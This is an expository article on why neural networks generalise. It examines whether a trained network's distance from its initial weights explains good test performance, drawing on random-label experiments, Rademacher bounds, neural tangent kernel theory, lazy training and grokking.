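# Why distance from initialisation can explain generalisation: sparse weight updates, lottery tickets and the norm of weight changes

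## The puzzle of generalisation and the proposed answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for instance, multiplies the pixel values of a photograph by a matrix of weights, sets the negative results to zero, and repeats the operation over several layers until it has one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The initialisation, w0, is the set of values the weights have before training, which are usually random. Gradient descent then changes the weights in steps. Each step calculates how the error on the training examples depends on each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant, uses a small batch of examples at each step.

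A trained network is useful only if it does well on examples outside its training data. The generalisation gap is the network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, lists the traditional ways to keep this gap small: use fewer weights than training examples, add a penalty that favours small weights, or stop training before the fit is perfect. Yet modern networks often have far more weights than examples, reach zero training error without a penalty, and still do reasonably well on new data. One proposed explanation is that training leaves a network near its initialisation, so it can reach far fewer functions than its number of weights suggests.

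### The random-label experiment

The best-known form of the puzzle comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks on the true labels, then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The second task contains nothing to learn, because the labels no longer have any connection with the images.

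The networks fitted the random labels anyway. These are the results for three of them, with weight penalties and other such aids switched off:

| Network | Weights (p) | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
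| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. There, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The two runs of the small Inception network used the same architecture, number of weights, number of examples and training algorithm, yet the generalisation gap is about 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other. The size of the network therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can anything else the two runs share. Explicit penalties do not explain it either. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and randomly cropped training images, the same network reached 89.05% on the test set, only about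 three points more than without them.

The table also shows that networks do not always generalise well. The plain network has the most weights of the three and a gap of nearly 48 points on true labels. An explanation therefore has to distinguish true labels from random ones, and also networks that generalise well from networks of similar size that do not.

### Why a small set of functions generalises

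A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the gap, or on the test error, with high probability over the draw of the training examples. A standard older bound limits the gap to a constant times √(p/n). For the small Inception network, √(p/n) is about 5.7. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 1 or more is vacuous because it holds for every network, including one that has only memorised its data.

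To see where better bounds might come from, suppose we choose a single classifier before seeing any data. Its error on n random examples is a sample average, so Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability 1 − δ, it lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.006.

A trained network does not meet the condition, because the choice of classifier depended on the data. Among very many classifiers, a few will fit the training sample by luck, and training selects for a good fit. Uniform convergence is the guarantee that training and test error are close for every function in a set at once, so it covers whichever function training returns. If the set has K functions, one can allow each a failure probability of δ/K, and the limit on the gap between training and test error becomes √(ln(2K/δ)/2n).

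The limit depends on K only through its logarithm, so a set can be enormous and still count as small. With 50,000 examples, a set of 10^434 functions still has a limit of 0.1. But a set that contains a perfect fit for every possible labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes needs at least 10^50,000 functions, which raises the limit to 1.07 and makes it vacuous. This is why the random-label experiment seriously undermined explanations based on the whole set of functions a network can express.

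Weights vary continuously, so a real network can compute infinitely many functions and K is of no direct use. Theorists measure the size of the set in other ways. One of them is Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set F can fit random plus and minus signs on the training inputs:

R(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and E is the average over all choices of signs. Zhang and colleagues point out that this definition closely resembles the random-label experiment. If a network can fit any signs perfectly, R(F) is about 1 and the bound is uninformative.

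Most bounds for classifiers also contain the margin, which is how far the output for the correct class exceeds the highest other output. For two classes, the version that Nagarajan gives is

test error ≤ training error at margin γ + (2/γ) R(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where the first term also counts, in part, the examples that the network gets right by less than γ. A large margin means nothing by itself. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin and changes no answer, so a valid bound has to weigh the margin against the size of the weights. Two measures of size recur in this literature. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector. They can differ widely: a matrix with h ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a Frobenius norm of √h and a spectral norm of 1.

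### The proposed answer

If the full set of functions is too large, the natural move is to look at the part of it that training reaches. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, define the effective capacity of a network as a set of weights in which training ends with high probability, given the source of the data, the training algorithm and one particular initialisation. Their candidate for describing this set is the distance from initialisation, r, the Euclidean length of the whole weight change. The explanation then has three links:

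1. Training on real data ends at weights near w0.
2. The functions that the network computes with weights near w0 form a small set.
3. In a small set, training and test error are close for every function, and therefore for the trained network.

Earlier work measured the weights from zero, which makes even an untrained network count as more complex as it gets wider. In a layer with h inputs and h outputs, the usual random initialisation gives a weight matrix whose Frobenius norm grows as √h, so it is about 32 at width 1,000 and 100 at width 10,000. But an untrained network is a single function fixed before the data is seen, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its generalisation gap at any width. Measuring distance from the initial weights w0 sensibly gives an untrained network a value of zero, whatever its width.

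Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out why the random-label experiment threatens any explanation of this type. If the functions within reach of training formed a small set, training and test error would have to be close on random labels too. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would also have to be high, but in the experiment it was zero.

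The objection rules out a single small set that works for all data, but not a set that depends on the data. This is why the first link has to specify real data. Nagarajan and Kolter found that networks end further from w0 when more of the labels are random. A bound that grows with r can therefore be low for true labels and high for random ones, unlike a bound based on p. Since r is unknown before training, one proves the bound for balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on around w0, divides the permitted failure probability among them, and after training uses the smallest ball that contains the trained weights. Classical theory has long used nested sets in this way.

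Sterkenburg and colleagues warn that the theorems concern sets of functions. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data in the same general way. The theory therefore does not justify concluding that a network is simple, and so generalises, just because it stayed near its initialisation. That conclusion also needs a proof that the whole ball around w0 is small.

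Each link needs a different kind of evidence. Measurements of r in trained networks test the first, especially when researchers vary the width or the labels. The second must be settled by proving how complex the functions within distance r of w0 are and whether that complexity grows with the width. The third is already a theorem, so the doubt is whether the limit falls below 1 and whether r rises and falls with the observed gap.

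In a wide network, a short distance from initialisation may not be enough to explain generalisation. A corollary in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a generalisation bound for all weights within a given radius of an initialisation chosen without the data, provided that small changes to those weights barely change the outputs. The bound has no separate term for the number of weights, but it grows with the radius multiplied by roughly the square root of the width, so even a short radius may allow too large a set of weights. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, report that existing bounds based on the Frobenius norm of the weight change are often vacuous in practice, but they consider the general direction promising and obtain bounds below 1 for two-layer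 networks.

### Small changes and sparse changes

"Near the initialisation" can mean either that the change in the weights is short, so that r is small, or that it is sparse, so that most weights keep exactly their initial values, however much the others change.

A model with two weights shows that the solution nearest to the initialisation can change more weights than necessary. The weights start at (3, 0), and the training data require that w1 + w2 = 5. The solutions are the pairs (4 + t, 1 − t), where t is any real number. Their squared distance from the start is (1 + t)² + (1 − t)² = 2 + 2t², which is smallest at t = 0. The nearest solution is therefore (4, 1), which changes both weights and lies at distance √2, about 1.41. The solution (5, 0) changes only one weight but lies at distance 2.

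Gradient descent on the squared error converges to (4, 1). The error depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and each weight rises by 1 in total. Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for linear models. Each step of stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so a model that starts at zero ends at a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it is the shortest exact solution. From any other starting point, the same reasoning shows that the change in the weights is the shortest one that fits the data exactly. This is implicit regularisation, a bias towards some solutions that comes from the algorithm rather than from an added penalty.

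The choice of solution affects predictions on new data. Suppose the output for a new input is w1 − w2. The initial weights and the nearest solution both give 3, because the training data don't constrain this difference and gradient descent doesn't change it. The sparse solution gives 5. Which answer is better depends on the correct output for the new input, which neither distance nor sparsity can determine. The prediction also depends on the initialisation, since gradient descent from (0, 0) would have reached (2.5, 2.5), which gives 0.

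The linear case also gives a first reason for caution about the third link, because changing how images are represented can lower the error while raising the norm. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm solution for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. When they first processed the images with a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose to 390. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that simple linear models can also combine a perfect fit with good predictions, and disputes on such grounds that neural networks need a separate theory of generalisation.

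In a network with many weights, the length of a change does not determine how sparse it is. With a million weights, adding 0.001 to every weight produces a change of length 1, and so does adding 1 to a single weight. The reasons for expecting a small set of functions also differ. Weights within a short distance of w0 may give a small set because the outputs cannot move much. Sparse changes may give one because there are only so many ways to choose a few weights and assign them values to limited precision, however large those values are. Measuring r therefore does not show whether a change is sparse. The lottery ticket experiments, which look for small subnetworks that can learn by themselves from their original initial weights, concern sparsity and do not establish that r is small. Sparsity also needs its own explanation, since plain gradient descent in the two-weight model changed both weights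 by the same amount.

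## Wider networks do not move further from their starting weights

You can check whether training ends near w0 by saving the weights before and after training and computing r. Nagarajan and Kolter, who first presented their results at a workshop in 2017, did this while varying the width of the network, the number of training examples and the share of corrupted labels. Width is the critical variable because, if r grew steadily with the number of hidden units h in each layer, distance could hardly explain why very wide networks generalise at least as well as narrow ones.

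### Width, label noise and the amount of data

Their networks had four hidden layers of equal width, with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 examples. The loss was either squared error or cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class.

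The distance depends on when training stops. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the weights can keep moving long after every training example is correct. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore trained all widths to the same level of fit:

| Dataset | Labels | Loss | Training stopped when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | True or partly random | Cross-entropy | 99% of examples had a margin of at least 10 |
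| MNIST | True | Squared error | Loss fell below 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | True | Squared error | Loss fell below 0.02 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Random, +1 or −1 | Squared error | Loss reached 0.1 |
| MNIST, two classes | Partly random | Squared error | Loss reached 0.1 |

As the networks got wider, r mostly stayed constant or fell. This held for both datasets, both losses, and true and random labels. At very large widths r sometimes rose slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of h. The error on new data also stayed level or fell.

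If r stays constant as a network gets wider, each weight changes less. A layer with h inputs and h outputs has h² weights, so a change of length r alters a typical weight by r/h. The initial weights have a typical size of 1/√h, so the relative change is r/√h. If r is 10, the weights change by about their own size at width 100, but by only about a tenth of their size at width 10,000.

*Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) also reports that trained weights stay close to their initial values in large networks, and suggests that each hidden unit needs less tuning when there are more units. Lei and Xie trained two-layer networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. They measured the path-norm of the change, a weighted distance that multiplies the change in each hidden unit's incoming weights by the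 size of its outgoing weight and sums the results. This distance hardly varied with width, and was far smaller than the same quantity measured from zero. But the task is easy, and they stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 passes through the data, so the networks may not have fitted their data perfectly.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, r increased with label noise, and more steeply when the training set was larger. They used the same stopping rule at every noise level, so a stricter rule for noisy labels cannot explain the increase. However, r did not grow with width on random labels either, so a constant r across widths does not show that a network has learned a real pattern. Only the value of r distinguishes training on true labels from training on random ones. The squared-error runs with noisy labels stopped at around 10% of the initial loss, well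 short of the complete memorisation that Zhang and colleagues observed.

The third result is that, with true labels, r grew roughly as n^0.25 to n^0.4, so ten times as many examples increased it by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. A larger r raises a distance-based bound, even though more data should reduce the generalisation gap.

### Why the origin is the wrong reference point

The norm of a layer's weights, which is their distance from the origin where every weight is zero, grows with the layer's width h even before training. The usual Xavier initialisation draws each weight of an h by h layer from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√h. The h² squared weights average about 1/h, so they sum to about h, and the norm is about √h. A layer of width 1,024 therefore starts with a norm of about 32. If training moves its weights by a distance of 3, the norm stays between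 about 29 and 35, so it still mostly reflects the layer's width.

Nagarajan and Kolter turned this into a formal argument about untrained networks. They considered an earlier measure, the product of the squared Frobenius norms of all the layers. A network with d weight matrices has d − 2 of size h by h, so the product grows as h^(d−2) at initialisation. With four hidden layers, d is 5 and the product grows as h³, so increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by a million. Yet the untrained network's generalisation gap stays of order 1/√n at every width.

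Measuring distance from another fixed point would work no better than measuring it from the origin. Two independent random initialisations of the same layer lie about √(2h) apart, which is 45 at width h = 1,024, and there is little reason to expect gradient descent to bring them to the same neighbourhood.

The same problem affects bounds that do not mention the width h. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) points out that bounds based on the norm of the trained weights can still grow as √h, because the norm does. In a small experiment in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), the norm after training depended strongly on the starting weights. Two-layer networks learned 32 data points from either a standard random initialisation or one extremely close to zero. The squared norm after training kept rising with width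 under the standard initialisation, but approached the theoretical minimum under the near-zero one.

The spectral norm avoids part of the problem, since it is roughly the same for random layers of any width. But a limit on the distance r also limits the spectral norm of every layer, which can exceed its initial value by at most r. A limit on the spectral norm does not limit r in the same way, because a weight change with a small spectral norm can still cover a large distance. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore regard a width-independent distance as the stronger finding and the better one to build on.

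### Effective capacity for a fixed initialisation

To use this finding in a bound, we need to define the set of functions it describes. The effective capacity does this. It is the set of weights that contains the result of training from a given w0 with probability at least 1 − δ, when the network is trained to zero loss on a random sample of n examples.

The set of all possible weights trivially meets this condition, so the task is to find a much smaller set that also meets it. If the Rademacher complexity of that smaller set has an upper bound that does not depend on h, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap does not depend on h either.

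Fixing the initialisation w0 matters because a network can compute the same function with many different weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's outputs, and a layer of h units can be ordered in h! ways. A set of weights that had to cover all initialisations would therefore contain distant copies of the same functions. Nagarajan and Kolter credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with the idea of using the initialisation to deal with such symmetries.

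On their workshop poster, Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that the effective capacity lies in a ball around w0 whose radius does not depend on the width. The measurements support this conjecture but do not prove it, because the definition of effective capacity requires training to zero loss and the experiments stopped earlier. Distances from individual runs also do not give a radius that holds for nearly every sample.

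### The theorem for linear networks

Even if the conjecture is true, the networks inside the ball might still be able to fit more and more random labels as h grows. Nagarajan and Kolter first tested this on linear networks, which have the same layers but no ReLUs. They reasoned that if the complexity of the ball had grown with width even in linear networks, there would have been no hope of avoiding that growth in ReLU networks.

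It did not grow. For a linear network with d weight matrices, Xavier initialisation and inputs xᵢ, the Rademacher complexity of all networks within distance r of w0 is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

d · cᵈ · (r + 1)ᵈ · max‖xᵢ‖ / √n

where c is roughly constant and ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of an input.

The proof removes one layer at a time. Let Z be the initial matrix of layer k and W any matrix the ball allows. Multiply the layer's output for each training example by its random sign σᵢ, add up the results, and call the sum sₖ. Leaving out the constant terms called biases, linearity gives

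sₖ = W sₖ₋₁

so sₖ is at most as long as sₖ₋₁ times the spectral norm of W. That norm is at most the spectral norm of Z plus the Frobenius norm of W − Z. The first of these is about constant at any width, and the second is at most r. Each layer therefore contributes a factor of order r + 1, with no h in it. After d layers only the signed sum of the inputs is left. Random signs mostly cancel, so its length is at most about √n times that of the longest input, and dividing by n leaves the 1/√n in the bound. The biases account for the extra factor d.

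The theorem shows that adding units does not by itself make the ball more complex, but it is useless as a numerical guarantee. With five matrices, r = 10, 60,000 inputs of length 1, and c and the hidden factors set to 1, the expression comes to about 3,300. Another limitation is that a linear network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has.

### What changes with ReLUs

In a ReLU network, the last matrix can still be factored out of the sum, but the one before it can't, because the ReLUs are applied after it. For example, if the sum includes an input x and its opposite −x, both with a plus sign, their outputs cancel in a linear layer without biases. With ReLUs, a unit that receives t from one input receives −t from the other, and its two outputs add up to |t|.

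Taking the absolute value of every weight can greatly increase the spectral norm of a wide layer. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, give the example of an h by h matrix whose entries are 1/√h or −1/√h at random. On average, its spectral norm stays below a constant that does not depend on h. Replacing every entry with its absolute value raises the spectral norm to √h. They prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and bounded spectral norms can fit every labelling of a set of points whose size grows in proportion to h, provided the inputs have enough dimensions. With linear units, the number of points does not depend on h.

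The linear proof uses r only to limit spectral norms, so its strategy cannot work for ReLUs. The result might still hold, because the ball around w0 contains far fewer matrices than a limit on the spectral norm allows. Vardi and colleagues also show that a limit on the Frobenius norm is sufficient, but they measure the norm from zero, and a standard initialisation already has a norm of √h. Lei and Xie explain why older ReLU proofs do not transfer to a ball around w0. Those proofs factor out the length of each unit's weights, which works because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, but the length of a change from non-zero weights does not factor out in this way.

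Nagarajan and Kolter proved that a ReLU network's outputs, and their gradients with respect to the weights, have bounds that depend on the distance from initialisation, r, but not on the width, h. This does not bound the complexity, because bounded outputs can still follow very many patterns. Nagarajan and Kolter also estimated the complexity by using gradient descent to match random labels as closely as possible. According to their poster, the estimate rose at most logarithmically with width. The true value could be higher, because gradient descent may miss the best match.

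They left three questions open: why training stays close to w0, whether the complexity of the ReLU networks in a ball around w0 is independent of width, and, if not, whether training reaches only a smaller part of the ball. The poster suggests dividing the ball into regions where few or no ReLUs switch between zero and active. Where none switch, the network behaves like a linear one on the training examples.

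*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) partly answers the second question by showing that a short distance from initialisation is not enough in general to guarantee generalisation. The paper studies a single matrix followed by a fixed function whose output never changes by more than its input does. For any n, it constructs a small initial matrix and n inputs such that changing the matrix by a distance of at most 1 can fit any labelling. The initial matrix gives each input a code for its position in the list, the change adds a copy of all n labels, and the fixed function uses the code to look up the right label. The construction depends on a fixed function designed for this lookup.

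Better bounds are known for ordinary networks with one hidden layer. Magen and Shamir prove a bound based on r that does not depend on the width, but it requires smooth hidden units, which excludes ReLUs. Lei and Xie's bound covers ReLUs and depends only logarithmically on the width, but it uses the path-norm of the weight change rather than r.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, prove a limit on the number of units that switch on or off near w0 in deep ReLU networks and obtain an error bound that shrinks as 1/n. They assume that a linear model built from the network's initial gradients can separate the classes with a margin γ, and they need a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ for L hidden layers. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments use four hidden layers, which would require more than four billion units per layer even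 with γ = 1 and all constants ignored.

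## Very wide two-layer networks that barely move

Nagarajan and Kolter left open why training stays close to w0. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the form of each gradient step explains why. A wide enough network behaves almost like a linear model, so theorists can calculate how far its weights will move from the training data alone. But networks that behave this way often predict worse than networks whose weights move further.

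### The exact fit nearest the starting point

Consider a linear model with p weights, trained on n < p examples. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs xᵢ, which we assume are linearly independent, and let y be the vector of labels. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, each gradient step adds only a linear combination of these inputs to the weights, so the total change w − w0 from the initial weights w0 is also a linear combination of them.

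Suppose training ends at an exact fit w, and let w′ be any other exact fit. The two give the same output on every training input, so their difference is perpendicular to every input, and therefore also to w − w0. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖w′ − w0‖² = ‖w − w0‖² + ‖w′ − w‖²

so w is the exact fit nearest to w0. Solving for the combination of inputs also gives the distance:

r² = (y − Xw0)ᵀ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ (y − Xw0)

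The vector y − Xw0 holds the errors before training, and XXᵀ holds the dot products between all pairs of inputs. In the earlier model with two weights, the initial error is 2 and the single dot product is 2, so r² = 2, as before.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that the step size does not affect this result, as long as training reaches an exact fit. For a linear model that starts at zero, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that the exact fit with the smallest weight norm has a test error bound that shrinks as 1/n.

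### Why a very wide network is nearly linear

A network's output f(w, x) is not linear in its weights, but close to w0 we can approximate it by

f(w, x) ≈ f(w0, x) + ∇f(w0, x)·(w − w0)

The gradient ∇f(w0, x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight at the start of training. The approximation is a linear model with this gradient as its input, so the derivation above applies with dot products of gradients in place of dot products of inputs. The dot product of the gradients for two inputs x and x′ is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′). It is large when a weight change that raises the output for x also raises it for x′.

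Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers, this kernel does not depend on the random draw of the initial weights and stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, found that the linear approximation's predictions closely matched those of networks of practical width. For wide two-layer networks, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proved that gradient descent on the linear approximation converges to the weights nearest w0 that fit the training data exactly, if the learning rate is small enough.

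A short calculation shows why width has this effect. Take a network with h ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√h) Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x)

where each aᵣ is fixed at +1 or −1 and training changes only the incoming weights wᵣ. For an input x of length 1, about half the units are active at the start. Moving the weights of each active unit by a distance s in the helpful direction changes the output by (1/√h) × (h/2) × s, or s√h/2. Raising the output by 1 therefore takes s = 2/√h, which is 0.2 at width 100 and 0.02 at width 10,000. The total distance is √(h/2) × 2/√h = √2 at any width.

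A unit can switch between zero and active only if wᵣ·x starts within s of zero. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, at most about 16% of units meet this condition at width 100, and 1.6% at width 10,000. If no unit switched, the output would be exactly linear in the weights wᵣ. Training in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model is called the lazy regime.

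### How the labels determine the distance

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed this network for inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1. At large width, its kernel matrix H has the entries

Hᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π

This is the dot product of two inputs multiplied by the probability that a random unit is active on both. It equals 1/2 for identical inputs and 0 for inputs at right angles. They proved that, throughout training,

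r ≤ √(yᵀH⁻¹y)

plus terms that become negligible when the initial weights are small enough and the network is wide enough. The formula is the linear one with H in place of XXᵀ and initial outputs close to zero.

The labels affect how far the weights must move, as an example with two training images shows. If the images' dot product is 0.9, the off-diagonal entry of H is about 0.385. Fitting the label +1 for both images requires a distance of about 1.5, while fitting +1 for one and −1 for the other requires about 4.2, because most weight changes that raise one output also raise the other.

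For n images, we can split the labels into patterns given by the eigenvectors vᵢ of H, which have eigenvalues λᵢ. Then

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ (vᵢ·y)² / λᵢ

so a pattern with a small eigenvalue requires a large movement. It also takes longer to learn, because k steps of gradient descent multiply the remaining error in pattern i by (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ, where η is the step size. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie mostly along the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains why random labels take longer to fit, as well as why they push the weights further from w0.

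The bound on test error requires one more step, which is to show that the networks near w0 form a small set. Arora and colleagues limited both the total distance r and the distance ρ that any single unit may move. They proved that the Rademacher complexity of this set is about r/√(2n), plus terms that vanish with increasing width because ρ shrinks as 1/√h. For this type of network, the limit on single units therefore removes the dependence on width that Nagarajan and Kolter could not rule out for ReLU networks. Inserting the limit on r gives

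test error ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n)

plus a term of order √(log n / n). The width does not appear, and one can calculate the main term before training the network.

The bound is vacuous on random labels, as it must be. The diagonal entries of H are all 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2 and their inverses average at least 2. This means that yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n over random labels of ±1, which corresponds to a bound of 2 or more. Arora and colleagues prove that √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3 for any number of examples if the labels are instead a linear function β·x with β of length 1. With 10,000 examples, the main term is then at most about 0.04.

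They tested the bound on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and 10,000 hidden units. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the bound's main term rose, closely following the rise in test error.

The theorem requires far wider networks than these. Its result on training speed, for example, needs a width that grows at least as n⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that the output weights stay fixed. Lei and Xie point out that in ordinary training the distance the top layer moves is close to its final norm, so its initial weights are little help in predicting its final ones. For deeper networks, *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites a similar bound by Cao and Gu that is larger by a factor proportional to the number of layers.

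### Penalising distance when some labels are wrong

If wrong labels force the weights to move further, a penalty on distance should make those labels harder to memorise. In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) added (μ/2)r² to the squared error, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that, in the lazy regime, gradient descent with this penalty converges to the solution of kernel ridge regression, which replaces the inverse kernel matrix K⁻¹ with (K + μI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

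As a result, the network fits only a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) of each label pattern. With μ = 1, it learns 99% of a pattern with eigenvalue 100 but only 1% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01. This mostly preserves the true labels and filters out much of the noise. Hu and colleagues also proved a bound on the network's error on correctly labelled data. The bound's main term depends on the true labels, even though training uses the noisy ones. It is larger than the corresponding bound for clean training labels by a factor of order √μ, and μ can grow slowly with n to suppress the noise.

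They tested the penalty on two two-class tasks. A network with 10,000 hidden units learned to tell the digits 5 and 8 apart, and an 11-layer convolutional network learned to tell aeroplanes from cars. On both tasks, the penalty gave a lower test error than plain training and performed about as well as early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the slowly learned patterns. The weights moved only slightly in both networks, which suggests the theory applies to them.

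On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues used a different method with a larger network, ResNet-34. Each training example gets its own adjustable number, which training adds to the network's output for that example and which can absorb a wrong label. These numbers play no part in predictions. In the lazy regime, this method takes the weights along exactly the same path as the distance penalty. The test accuracies with squared error were:

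| Share of wrong labels | Early stopping | Extra number for each example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.88% | 94.25% |
| 20% | 89.96% | 92.31% |
| 40% | 85.92% | 88.92% |
| 60% | 78.68% | 83.90% |

These gains are not direct evidence for the distance penalty. Hu and colleagues think ResNet-34 was probably outside the lazy regime, and the two methods need not be equivalent there.

### Small movement without better predictions

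*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that lazy training does not require a wide network. If a model's initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large constant α, the weights need to change only about 1/α as much to produce the same outputs. The paper proved that, for large α, r shrinks as 1/α and the gap between the paths of the weights and the linear model shrinks even faster. Almost any smooth model can therefore fit its data with an arbitrarily small r.

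The generalisation bounds still hold, because multiplying every output by α also multiplies the Rademacher complexity by α, which cancels the effect of the smaller distance. But a value of r is uninformative unless we also know how strongly the outputs respond to the weights.

Chizat and colleagues then trained two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, both normally and lazily, with α = 10⁷. They had widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18 sevenfold to favour the lazy versions.

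| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks have no generalisation gap only because they also do badly on the training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to very small eigenvalues, which make some label patterns too slow to learn. The experiment therefore does not show how well a lazy network would generalise if it fit the training data exactly. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that avoids this problem and reaches 77.4% accuracy, well below the normal networks.

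Their experiments on artificial data avoid some of this difficulty. A network with three hidden units generated the labels, and a larger network was trained to reproduce them. In a two-dimensional example, the larger network fitted the training data almost perfectly with either small or large initial weights. Its units turned towards the directions used by the three units when the initial weights were small, but training was lazy and the units barely moved when the weights were large. In 100 dimensions, the test loss increased as the initial weights got larger.

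They also varied the width with two different output factors. With a factor of 1/√h, as in Arora and colleagues' network, training became lazy and generalisation was poor at large widths. With a factor of 1/h, the test error stayed fairly close to zero. With this smaller factor, the units must together move much further to change the output, so r has to grow roughly as √h. In this comparison, the networks that moved further from initialisation made better predictions.

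### Generalising after leaving the lazy regime

In some experiments, a single network moves from lazy training to a better solution further from its initialisation. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the network first approaches the lazy solution and later changes its features, the input properties to which its hidden units respond.

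The main example is a two-layer network that learns the function y = ½(β·x)², where x has D dimensions and β is a fixed direction. The initial kernel strongly favours functions that are linear in x, which don't help here. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the quadratic function, whereas a network that can turn its units towards β needs only on the order of D. In 100 dimensions, that means roughly 10,000 examples for the lazy network and 100 for the other.

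Grokking occurs between these two limits. At first, the network fits the training data partly with a linear function, and the test loss rises. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the units begin to align with β and the test loss falls. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without delay with 500.

Kumar and colleagues could control the delay with the output factor α. Raising α kept the network lazy for longer and lengthened the delay, while lowering it enough removed the delay. Lowering α also removed grokking on MNIST and in a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on modular addition. *Position* (2025) similarly describes grokking as the result of a poor initialisation, and recommends smaller initial weights or larger target values so that the network learns features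 from the start.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short distance causes good generalisation. The output factor is constant within a run, so rescaling cannot explain the improvement. Since the lazy solution is approximately the nearest exact fit, a later solution that also fits the data will generally be further from w0.

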